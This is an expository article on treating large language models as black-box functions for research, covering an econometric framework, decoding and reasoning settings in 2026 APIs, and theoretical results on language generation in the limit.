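# Language models as black-box functions, and what can be verified without their internals

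## What does it mean to treat a language model as a black-box function?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, usually a whole common word or part of a rarer one. The network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. ChatGPT and Claude are commercial products built on large language models.

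In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, separates this stage from post-training, in which developers train the model further to shape its behaviour, for example to follow instructions or give answers that human raters prefer. After that, the weights stay fixed, and users influence the output mainly through the prompt, the text they give the model.

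A researcher who uses a language model in a study usually doesn't know what text it was trained on, because the developer keeps that secret, or why a prompt led to a particular response. Even someone who has the weights can't read an explanation from them. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), on the use of language models in software engineering research, lists opacity and dependence on training data among the properties that distinguish these models from older, deterministic tools. Language models are therefore called black boxes, meaning that a person can observe their inputs and outputs but either cannot see their workings or chooses to ignore them.

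### What a user can see

How much a user can observe depends on what the developer releases. With plain black-box access, the user can only send prompts and read responses, but that is enough to measure some of the model's behavior. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a method that uses only responses to estimate how likely a model is to give each answer to a prompt. The user collects many responses to the same prompt under the same settings and groups those that amount to the same answer. Each group's share of the responses is the estimated probability of that answer.

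Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9. Estimating that probability by repeated prompting, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 900 calls. An interface with log probabilities returns it in one call as −0.105, the natural logarithm of 0.9. If the model would produce a long passage only once in a billion attempts, repeated prompting would take too many calls, so log probabilities are the only practical way to measure the passage's probability.

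The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, as Meta did with its Llama family. Anyone can then download a copy and run it unchanged for years, and that copy cannot have learned from anything written after its release. A developer can publish the parameters without disclosing the training data. A few model families, such as StoriesLM, which economists use for historical work, come with time-stamped training data, so users know which years the text covers.

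### One definition, two algorithms

In the econometrics paper *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) seek a list of the assumptions that a researcher must defend before reading a language model's results in a particular way. Econometricians already have such a list for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, and they derive it from the exact arithmetic of the method. Nobody can repeat that derivation for a network with billions of parameters and an undisclosed training set, so the paper defines a language model by what goes in and what comes out, which is all the user can see.

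Write $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all strings, meaning all pieces of text up to some finite length. A training dataset is any collection of strings. The notation for it is a very long vector $t$ with one entry $t_\sigma$ for each string $\sigma$, equal to 1 if the collection contains the string and 0 if not. A language model is then any mapping that takes a training dataset and returns a mapping from strings to strings:

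$$t \;\longmapsto\; m(\cdot\,;t), \qquad m(\cdot\,;t):\Sigma^*\to\Sigma^*.$$

The response to a prompt $\sigma$ is $m(\sigma;t)$. This definition is so loose that a program that returned "no" to every prompt, whatever its training data, would qualify as a language model. The vector $t$ records only whether a string is present in the training data, so a text gets a 1 whether it occurs once or a thousand times. The number and order of repetitions therefore have to count as part of the training procedure.

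A mapping that returns another mapping amounts to two algorithms. The training algorithm turns the training texts $t$, including those used for later tuning, into a working model. It comprises the architecture, the pretraining and the tuning. Its output is the text generator $m(\cdot\,;t)$, the only part a user interacts with. Prompt wording, sampling settings and intermediate reasoning count as features of the text generator.

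The split matters because training, which takes months, is finished before the user types anything. An instruction to disregard all events after 1995, for example, is part of the prompt, so it changes $\sigma$ and may well change the response, but $t$ stays the same and no retraining happens. One can picture the text generator as a finished table with a row for each possible prompt, where a different instruction leads the user to a different row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of only ten tokens need about $10^{47}$ rows. A user with black-box access can therefore read only a tiny fraction of the table, and anything else they believe about the model is an inference from those rows.

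Since $t$ appears in the definition as a variable, one could ask how the model would have turned out with other training data. Statistical theories of learning often do this by treating the training set as a random draw and averaging over the draws. Ludwig and colleagues let $T$ stand for the training dataset as an unknown and $t$ for the one the developer actually used, and they carry out their analysis conditional on $T=t$. This suits someone who forecasts with one commercial model, because they want to know about that model and not about others the developer might have trained on different web data. Nor could anyone observe those other models in useful numbers, because a typical pretraining run uses trillions of data points and takes months on thousands of processors, according to *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026).

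Conditioning on $t$ also simplifies the statistics. Because $m(\cdot\,;t)$ is then a single fixed function, its error on a given text is a fixed property of that text, like a person's height. Chance enters only through which texts the researcher collects, so existing theorems on sampling from a finite population apply. However, every result concerns only one text generator. A new version of a model, even under the same brand name, is a new function, and the old results do not apply to it.

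### What the abstraction buys and what it costs

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan say they work at this level because they want a condition that lasts. Developers keep changing architectures and training methods, and a condition that mentions neither still applies when they change. By the time the three revised *Large Language Models* (2025), developers had introduced reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The revision covers both, and the definition did not have to change. The paper is now background reading for *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (2026), the methods lectures of NBER, the main American research network in economics.

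Ludwig and colleagues also argue that economists already treat their tools as black boxes. Few could describe how their software computes a least-squares fit, but they use the result without worry because they know it minimises the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the line and the data). The comparison is limited, because that property is mathematically guaranteed and users can confirm it on any dataset, whereas a language model comes with no such guarantee. If a study needs the model's labels to match an expert's, for example, the researcher has to show that they do for that particular model and those particular texts.

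The drawback of this definition is that it doesn't explain why an output occurs. If a model files a bill about a national park under defence, we can record that $m(r;t)$ equals "defence", but we can't tell from this whether an odd word or a mistake in the training data caused the error, or whether rewording would remove it. How much this matters is debatable. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that inspecting a network's parameters directly generally doesn't reveal how it arrives at its outputs in a way people can interpret, which suggests that researchers often lose little by not looking inside. They also think the opacity may be harmless when the aim is to predict, but consequential when the outputs become variables in a further analysis, because someone then has to interpret what those variables capture.

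### Forecasting bills and labelling bills

For example, the Congressional Bills Project, a public database, holds short descriptions of more than 400,000 bills from the US Congress. One describes a bill to "revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park" in Oregon. In the notation of Ludwig and colleagues, each description is a text piece $r$, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of all text pieces relevant to the question. The researcher can link each text piece to an outcome $Y_r$, such as whether the bill passed, and to covariates $W_r$, such as the sponsor's party.

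A political scientist might wonder whether a bill's wording gives away its fate. This is a prediction problem. The researcher sends the model each description with a request for a forecast, receives $\hat Y_r=m(r;t)$, and averages the errors over the sample:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} D_r\,\ell\big(Y_r,\,m(r;t)\big).$$

Here $D_r$ is 1 for bills in the sample and 0 for the rest, $N$ is the number of bills in the sample, and $\ell$ is a penalty for error, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The researcher uses this average to estimate the average penalty over a larger population of bills, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the sampled bills were in the model's training data. The average also needs a baseline for comparison. In a random sample of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016, 7.4% passed the House of Representatives and 6.0% passed the Senate. A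 program that returns "no" to every prompt would therefore be right about 92.6% of the time for the House and 94.0% for the Senate.

A study of whether Democrats and Republicans sponsor bills on different subjects needs the policy topic of each bill, $V_r$, which somebody has to find by reading the bill's description. Ludwig and colleagues write $V_r=f^*(r)$, where $f^*$ is the procedure the researcher would use if time and money were no constraint. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) gives the example of a careful written rubric that experts apply to every document in short sessions. The output of $f^*$ is the reference measurement, a standard that the researcher picks and has to defend. The Congressional Bills Project did this work with annotators who first trained for a full academic quarter.

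Most researchers cannot afford that, so they prompt a model for the label instead, $\hat V_r=m(r;t)$, and use it in their analysis. This is an estimation problem because the labels are used to estimate a quantity that relates them to other variables. Let $V_r$ be 1 for health bills and 0 for others, and let $W_r$ be 1 for Democratic sponsors and 0 for Republican ones. A regression of topic on party then gives the share of health bills among Democratic bills minus the share among Republican bills.

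Both studies apply the same kind of function to the same texts, but mistakes have different consequences. In the forecasting study, the public record shows what happened to each bill, so every mistake is visible and counts toward the average loss. The researcher in the labelling study does not have the correct labels. Suppose that the parties sponsor equal numbers of bills and that 10% of each party's bills concern health. Suppose the model finds all the Democratic health bills but only seven in ten of the Republican ones, and makes no other errors. It labels 98.5% of the bills correctly, but the regression shows a gap of three percentage points between the parties when there is none. The researcher could not detect this problem from the output without some hand-labelled bills to compare against.

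### Research context and guarantee

The conclusions a study can support also depend on how the researcher chose the texts and what the researcher knows about the model. Ludwig and colleagues formalize both.

A research context $Q$ is a joint probability distribution over the pair $(D,T)$, where $D$ records which strings the researcher collects and $T$ records which strings are in the training data. The probabilities for $D$ describe a procedure the researcher controls, such as a random draw from all bills since 1973 or from the health bills of a single Congress. The training data is already fixed, so the probabilities for $T$ only express the researcher's beliefs about it. For a description $r$ that has been on a public website for thirty years, the researcher might put the chance that it is in the training data ($T_r=1$) at 0.9. For a bill introduced after the release of an open-weight model,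 that chance is zero. The distribution has to be joint because the two collections may share a source. If the researcher and developer both drew on the same public archive, learning that a bill is in the sample makes it more likely that the bill is in the training data.

Ludwig and colleagues put two restrictions on $Q$. The expected size of the researcher's sample must not depend on the training data, and the distribution must factor string by string. Write $Q_\sigma$ for the joint distribution of the two entries that belong to a single string $\sigma$. The probability of any particular pair of collections $(d,t)$ is then a product with one factor per string:

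$$Q(d,t)=\prod_{\sigma}Q_\sigma(d_\sigma,t_\sigma).$$

This formula allows $D_\sigma$ and $T_\sigma$ to depend on each other for any one string, but assumes that different strings are independent. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple. It is probably false for the way bills enter training data, because a web crawler that picked up one description from an online archive very likely picked up the neighbouring ones too.

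The researcher usually knows only a few facts about the model's behaviour, such as a test score from the developer's announcement. A guarantee $\mathcal M$ is the set of all text generators consistent with those facts. The researcher knows that $m(\cdot\,;t)\in\mathcal M$ but nothing more about which member it is. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a score of at least 330 on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. The set contains every function from strings to strings that would score at least 330, however it is built and whatever it returns for prompts unrelated to the test.

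A conclusion follows from a guarantee only if it holds for every member of the set. Suppose a text generator scores 330 on the GRE, and we alter it to reverse its forecast whenever the prompt asks about the fate of a bill. The altered function still scores 330, because the GRE has no questions about the fate of bills, so it also belongs to $\mathcal M$. For any given bill, exactly one of the two functions forecasts correctly, so the score alone cannot establish that a model's forecast is right. A researcher who expects a high-scoring model to do well on bills is also assuming that, in the models developers actually build, the two abilities tend to occur together. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Each fact the researcher verifies about the model's behaviour on bills removes some functions from $\mathcal M$.

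## How do prompts, sampling, reasoning and preference tuning fit into one function?

Developers and users both make choices that affect a model's responses, from the number of parameters to the wording of a prompt. Under the black-box definition, a choice belongs to the training algorithm if it changes the weights, and to the text generator if it takes effect while the weights stay fixed. Most choices are easy to sort this way.

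### Sorting the ingredients

In the 2025 revision of *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan count the number of parameters, the length of text the network can process at once and the details of the optimisation as parts of the training algorithm. Post-training belongs there too, because each of its stages adjusts the weights. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with suitable answers. In preference tuning, human raters compare responses, and developers make the kind the raters prefer more probable. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program marks the model's answers to problems, such as those in mathematics, and training makes responses that reach correct answers more probable.

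Because $t$ covers all these stages, a bill's description counts as training data even if developers used it only in tuning. The raters' verdicts are harder to place because $t$ records only which strings are present. One can either enter a prompt, two responses and the verdict on them in $t$ as one long string, or treat the verdicts as part of the training algorithm.

On the other side of the definition, a researcher who wants a topic label for a bill first inserts its description $r$ into a template, which may include a persona such as "You are a legislative librarian". The model produces a raw response, and a short program extracts the label from it. Write $\pi$ for the template, $G$ for the step from prompt to raw response and $g$ for the extraction. The text generator in the study is all three together:

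$$m(r;t)=g\big(G(\pi(r);t)\big).$$

$G$ includes the decoding settings, which govern how the program picks each token, and the reasoning tokens, which are the text of a model's intermediate steps. The extraction step can matter as much as the rest. If the raw response is "Health, though one could also call it social welfare", a program that takes the first topic it finds records "health", while a program that accepts only one-word answers records a missing value. Ludwig and colleagues take the extraction step as given and let the text generator stand for the final output.

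Both algorithms can involve choices by developers and researchers. A researcher with twenty hand-labelled bills can paste them into the prompt as examples, which changes only the text generator's input. The researcher can instead fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on those bills. This adds strings to $t$ and changes the weights, which produces a new text generator. Dell and Rambachan list fine-tuning data and tuning strategy alongside the rubric, the model and the prompt as choices that can each produce a different measure of the same concept. Developers also set many features of the text generator where users can't see them.

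### From a single response to a distribution

So far, $m(\sigma;t)$ has been one response per prompt. Ludwig and colleagues interpret this as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Most deployed models sample their tokens instead, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Ludwig and colleagues note that their results extend to this case but require heavier notation.

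The extension replaces the single response with a probability distribution. Let $m(y\mid\sigma;t)$ be the probability that the response to prompt $\sigma$ is the string $y$. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, describe black-box models this way and build the probability of a whole response from those of its tokens:

$$m(y\mid\sigma;t)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P\big(y_i\mid y_{<i},\sigma;t\big).$$

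Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_i$ is the token in position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A deterministic model is the special case in which one response has probability 1.

Reasoning tokens add an average. If $z$ is the intermediate text and $y$ the answer that follows it, the user who sees only the answer faces

$$m(y\mid\sigma;t)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid\sigma;t)\,P(y\mid\sigma,z;t).$$

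This limits what log probabilities can reveal about a reasoning model. Suppose that a model classifies the same bill many times, and its reasoning favours "health" in 60% of runs and "social welfare" in 40%. Once the reasoning in a run has reached "health", the probability of writing that label may be close to 1, so its log probability would be close to 0. The 60% can be estimated only by calling the model repeatedly.

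Randomness also means that a model's error on a given bill can vary between calls, and only the average error over many calls is fixed. If a researcher labels each bill once and saves the labels, the dataset is fixed and the theorems on sampling from a finite population apply to it. But they apply only to those saved labels, and a colleague who reruns the program will get somewhat different ones.

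Ignoring the randomness of sampling causes the most trouble when comparing prompts. If a model returns one label with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, two calls with the identical prompt disagree 48% of the time. Someone who rewords the prompt, calls the model once more and gets a different label has learned almost nothing about the effect of the rewording. Rauba and colleagues instead collect many responses to the original prompt and many to a version with one token replaced by a close neighbour. They measure how similar the original responses are to one another, then how similar they are to the responses to the altered prompt. If the similarity changes by more than chance would explain, the replacement affected the responses. Their measure compares meanings, because "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" are different strings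 that give the same advice. In one of their examples, the responses to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

### Four ways to label a thousand bills

Temperature is the best-known decoding setting. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

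Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already more probable. Suppose the network assigns a bill 0.6 for "health" and 0.4 for "welfare", and each label is a single token. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, 0.52. This gives "health" a probability of about 0.69. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "health" approaches 1, and the limit is greedy decoding.

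A researcher can also call the model five times at temperature 1 and take the majority label. "Health" wins if it comes up three, four or five times, which happens with probability $0.346+0.259+0.078$, or about 0.68. More calls bring the result closer to that of greedy decoding, and with 101 calls "health" wins about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that a thousand bills all have these probabilities, and that 600 of them are health bills by the researcher's reference measurement. The schemes then give these results on average:

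| Scheme | Chance of "health" for each bill | Bills labelled "health" | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 1,000 | 600 |
| One call, temperature 0.5 | 69% | 692 | 538 |
| Majority of five calls, temperature 1 | 68% | 683 | 537 |
| One call, temperature 1 | 60% | 600 | 520 |

Every row uses the same network, weights and prompt, but each row is a different text generator. Greedy decoding gets the most labels right but estimates the share of health bills at 100%. A single call at temperature 1 gets the fewest labels right but estimates the share at 60%, which is correct. So a setting that works well for classifying individual bills may work badly for estimating how many concern health. The accurate estimate at temperature 1 depends on the network's probability of 0.6 matching the true share, which a researcher can't assume.

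Two other common settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example, top-k with $k=1$ and top-p with $p=0.5$ both leave only "health".

Probabilities are harder to calculate for longer responses because all these settings act on one token at a time. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.55 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a response with probability 0.33, although the response that starts with B has probability 0.36.

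### When the prompt is not the only input

Commercial products add memory, search and other components to the network. They can still be described as functions of the prompt if two calls with the same prompt always have the same distribution of responses. The function can include anything that stays constant between calls or depends only on the prompt. Anything that can vary while the prompt stays the same has to become an extra argument $x$, which makes the function $m(y\mid\sigma,x;t)$.

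**Conversation memory.** The weights don't change during a conversation, so the network can use earlier turns only if the program feeds them back in. If the user can see everything that goes back in, the function needs no extra argument, because the prompt is the whole conversation. When a researcher labels bills one after another in a single conversation, the prompt grows with each bill, and the label of the fortieth can depend on the 39 before it.

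Some interfaces also carry hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, so the function needs a hidden history $h$ as an argument. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning from these models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a colleague replays a saved conversation in an unlinked account, the request still succeeds, but the interface drops the earlier reasoning. The network then receives a different input even though the visible conversation is the same. If a product stores facts about a user across conversations, the function also needs those facts as an argument.

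**Hidden system prompts.** A system prompt is text that a developer or service operator places before the user's text. If it never changes, the user can treat it as part of the function without knowing what it contains. If the operator edits it, or if it includes today's date, the function needs the system prompt $s$ as an argument. The user may then see the model behave differently from one day to the next even though its weights haven't changed.

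**Web search and tools.** A model with a search tool writes a query, a program runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The response therefore depends on the state of the web at that moment, $w$, so the same prompt can produce a different answer next week. Search can also bring in material from after the training period, which matters for forecasting studies. A database that someone updates also needs its own argument in the function, but a calculator doesn't, because it always returns the same result for the same input. Adding $w$ as an argument keeps the definition correct, but nobody can record the entire web. It is better to switch search off, or to save the retrieved pages and supply them in the prompt, which turns $w$ into part of $\sigma$.

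**Routing among models.** Some services pass each request to one of several models. If $P(k\mid\sigma,c)$ is the probability that the service picks model $k$ under circumstances $c$, such as current demand, the user faces a mixture:

$$m(y\mid\sigma,c;t)=\sum_k P(k\mid\sigma,c)\,m_k(y\mid\sigma;t_k),$$

where $t$ now stands for the training datasets of all the models. If the choice depends only on the prompt, $c$ drops out and the mixture is still one function. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers that decline some requests to Claude Fable 5.2 on safety grounds, and customers can opt to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, answer those requests. In a study with this option on, a few bills about dangerous pathogens might get their labels from a different model, with different errors from the rest.

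Which model answers a request can also depend on the date. Since 8 October 2026, Google has routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the model's name and the prompt are no longer enough to identify the function.

**Variable reasoning.** According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models by default adjust the amount of reasoning to the complexity of the request. The function needs no extra argument for this, because complexity is a property of the prompt. If the user sets the reasoning level, that level is a known argument $e$. If a service shortened the reasoning when demand was high, demand would also have to be an argument, and the user would have no record of it.

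Google counts reasoning tokens towards the maximum output length, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns a truncated or empty response. In a labelling study, labels would then tend to be missing for the bills that took the most reasoning, which are probably the difficult ones.

A user who doesn't observe $x$ sees responses averaged over the values it takes. Repeated calls estimate that average only if they cover the usual range of conditions. A hundred calls within one minute probably share the same system prompt and search index, so they measure the distribution precisely for one value of $x$ and reveal little about the others.

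### The settings that remain in 2026

Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, and over the past year the major developers have withdrawn that control from their new models. In November 2025, Google still accepted a temperature for Gemini 3 but strongly recommended the default of 1.0 (*New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that lower values could lead to loops or worse performance. As of July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and Google plans for later generations to reject requests that include them. Google tells users to remove all three for Gemini 4.

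Anthropic made similar changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to omit the sampling settings. Reasoning is always on in that model, and five effort levels control its depth.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users must remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, but the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra does. A researcher who wants log probabilities from this family must therefore choose a model that offers "none" and accept the labels it gives without reasoning.

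Users of these commercial reasoning models therefore cannot request the greedy decoding that Ludwig and colleagues assume for simplicity. Google suggests using a system instruction with explicit rules to make responses more consistent. This may help a great deal, for instance by raising the probability of one answer about an ambiguous bill from 0.6 to 0.95, but the response is still a random draw. Users of an open-weight model can set any temperature and read every probability because they run the program themselves.

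The effort level has become the main setting besides the prompt, and it is easy to change by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high. Anthropic warns that a request without a specified level will succeed on either model, with the change visible only in cost, speed and results. Comparing the two models at their defaults would mix the effects of the model and the effort level.

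Software between the researcher and the developer can further obscure which settings were used. OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from many developers. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, sampling settings have no effect on that model, even though requests that include them succeed. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude models. A paper that reports "temperature 0" or "high effort" may therefore describe the request accurately even though the model never applied those settings.

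A researcher can partly check the decoding method by sending the same prompt several times, preferably with an ambiguous text. If two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, ten independent draws all agree less than 1% of the time, so ten identical labels would be good evidence of something close to greedy decoding. If one label has probability 0.99, ten independent draws all agree about 90% of the time, so agreement is much weaker evidence. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since the way a service runs the network can cause small differences even under greedy decoding.

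Some of the processing is hidden from the user. OpenRouter describes the "pro" variants of GPT-5.6 as reasoning in several passes before returning one final answer. Google shows only Gemini's final output by default. Users can request a summary of the reasoning, but the reasoning state itself is encrypted. A user can treat all this processing as part of $G$ and measure the answers, but cannot vary the hidden steps one at a time to see what each contributes.

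### Pretraining or tuning?

The same limitation applies to training. Suppose a model labels a bill on gun-injury research "health" where the experts chose "crime". The texts used in pretraining may mostly treat gun injuries as a public-health problem. Or the pretraining texts may have been balanced, and the raters in preference tuning may have favoured responses that took this view. Write $A$ for pretraining on texts $t_1$ and $B$ for the later tuning on texts $t_2$, so that

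$$m(\cdot\,;t)=B\big(A(t_1),t_2\big).$$

Different combinations of $A$, $B$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ can produce the same function on the left, with the same response distribution for every prompt. No prompt can then distinguish their histories. In practice, two histories would rarely produce exactly the same function, but a black-box user doesn't know what responses each would have produced, so even a difference would be hard to interpret. An unseen system prompt could also explain the label.

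Some developers of open-weight models publish the network both before and after tuning, so a researcher can give both versions the same text, ending in "Policy topic:", and compare the probabilities of the next token. If "health" has probability 0.5 before tuning and 0.9 after it, tuning raised the probability by 0.4 in this model. But the same tuning might have had no effect on a network with different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the label is due to each stage.

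The cause doesn't matter to a researcher who only needs correct labels, because the same text generator makes the same errors whatever its history. It does matter to someone who treats the responses as evidence about the training texts. For example, a sociologist might ask a model to complete sentences about a political party to learn how people write about that party online. If the raters preferred even-handed answers, the completions partly reflect that preference, and the sociologist can't subtract its influence using the tuned model's outputs alone.

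## What can be proved about every such function, whatever its architecture?

One can prove theorems about every function that turns training texts into a text generator, even without knowing a model's training history. Because these theorems assume nothing about the network, they need assumptions about the training texts and what counts as a correct output, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

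### Producing new strings without identifying the language

Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the econometric framework, also worked on a much more abstract question with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, and both players have the same numbered list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, \dots$, which may go on forever. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time. The order is up to the adversary, but every string of $K$ must eventually appear. At step $t$ the algorithm has the set $S_t$ of strings revealed so far and outputs a string $a_t$. It generates in the limit if, from some step $t^*$ onwards, every output is a new string of $K$:

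$$a_t\in K\setminus S_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge t^*.$$

Nobody tells the algorithm whether an output was correct.

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version, in which the algorithm must eventually name $K$ itself and never change its answer. He proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose the candidates are arithmetic progressions of integers, some running upwards from a first term and others running forever in both directions. The adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this went on forever, $K$ would be the progression that starts at −1, so a successful algorithm must eventually name it. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals −2 and resumes counting upwards until the algorithm names the progression that starts at −2, and so on. Continuing this way forever reveals every integer, so $K$ is the set of all integers, but the algorithm names a wrong language infinitely often.

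Generation is easy with the same candidates. Once the algorithm has two numbers $i<j$ with difference $b$, every candidate that contains both also contains $i+2b$, $i+3b$ and so on. It can output those numbers without identifying which progression is correct.

Other lists have no such safe strings, and generating from the first language on the list that contains $S_t$ can fail. If a language before $K$ contains all of $K$ and more, no revealed string ever rules it out, and the algorithm may output strings outside $K$ forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a language critical at step $t$ if it contains $S_t$ and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains $S_t$. Each critical language thus lies inside all the critical languages before it. $K$ eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier language that doesn't contain all of $K$ is missing a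 string of $K$, which the adversary must reveal at some point. At step $t$ the algorithm looks at the first $t$ languages and outputs a new string from the last critical one. Once $t$ is large enough, that language is either $K$ or a subset of $K$, so the output is valid even though the algorithm never determines which it is.

This works for every list of infinite languages, but it gives no bound on when the errors stop. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) wrote the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. The Lean version explicitly introduces the step $t^*$ after both the target language and the order of presentation, so it may depend on both. For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the stronger result that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough. For an infinite list there may be no such number. For example, if each candidate is a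 progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra integers, the adversary can begin with a million of the extras.

A developer who stops training after a finite amount of text therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the model is past $t^*$. The theorem also assumes that $K$ is on the list, that every string is either valid or invalid, and that the languages are infinite. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan instead limit the length of strings, which makes every language finite.

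### Validity against breadth

The algorithm can succeed by generating from ever smaller parts of $K$. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, point out that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors to hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods. They compare its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They leave open whether an algorithm must give up breadth for its output to become valid.

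In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered that it must for full breadth. They assume that the training strings are random draws from $K$, and that the trained model must eventually be able to produce all the unseen strings of $K$ and nothing outside it. They prove that a large class of models, including those that work by next-token prediction, cannot do this for most collections of languages. The difficulty is essentially Gold's, since covering all of $K$ without error is as hard as identifying it. If the training data also include strings marked as invalid, the task becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. They suggest that feedback in post-training may supply such negative examples.

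Partial breadth is easier. Suppose the strings of $K$ are ranked, for example by importance, and consider what share of the first $n$ strings the algorithm ever outputs as $n$ grows. Earlier work guaranteed at least one eighth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report that one valid algorithm achieves a half for every countable list, and that no algorithm can guarantee more. A string that the adversary reveals first no longer counts as new, so even a player who knew $K$ would lose about half the strings to the adversary. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, show that the share can reach 1 if a fixed fraction of the outputs, however small, may be repeats. They also object to the requirement that errors eventually stop, and let them continue forever as long as their frequency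 tends to zero. This improves coverage when the adversary permanently withholds much of $K$.

A generator might cover half of a language overall but hardly any of its strings on one topic. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share within every sufficiently large region of the language, and for some lists the best share that can be guaranteed is zero. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, an algorithm that does as well as possible on one target may have to do worse on another.

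These shares are calculated from the outputs of an infinite succession of models, because the algorithm keeps receiving examples forever. Mehrotra and colleagues contrast them with the strings that a single model could produce if training stopped at step $t$. For every countable list, some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to full coverage at infinitely many steps. For some lists, though, no algorithm can keep coverage above a fixed positive level at every late step. A deployed model corresponds to one step, and its user doesn't know whether coverage was high or low when training stopped.

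### Wrong strings in the training stream

Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that every revealed string is valid. Their algorithm depends on this, because if $S_t$ includes even one invalid string, the correct language $K$ no longer contains $S_t$, and the algorithm permanently discards $K$.

Mehrotra and colleagues repair this for streams with finitely many wrong strings by adding to the list every language that differs from a candidate by finitely many strings. The enlarged list is still countable, so the original algorithm works on it. For infinitely many wrong strings, they rank the languages by priority and demote a language each time the stream fits it badly. Wrong candidates keep moving down the ranking, while $K$ moves down only finitely often. This method works for every countable list if the share of wrong strings tends to zero, even when the adversary also leaves out infinitely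 many valid strings. Omissions do little harm because the game penalises invalid outputs but not missing ones.

A constant share of errors can make the task impossible. Suppose that up to 10% of the stream may be wrong, and that there are eleven candidate languages, one for each remainder on division by 11. Each language contains all the integers except those with its remainder. A stream that lists every integer in order is then about 9% wrong whichever language is the target. Every integer is invalid in one of the eleven languages, so whatever the algorithm outputs, it errs infinitely often for at least one of them.

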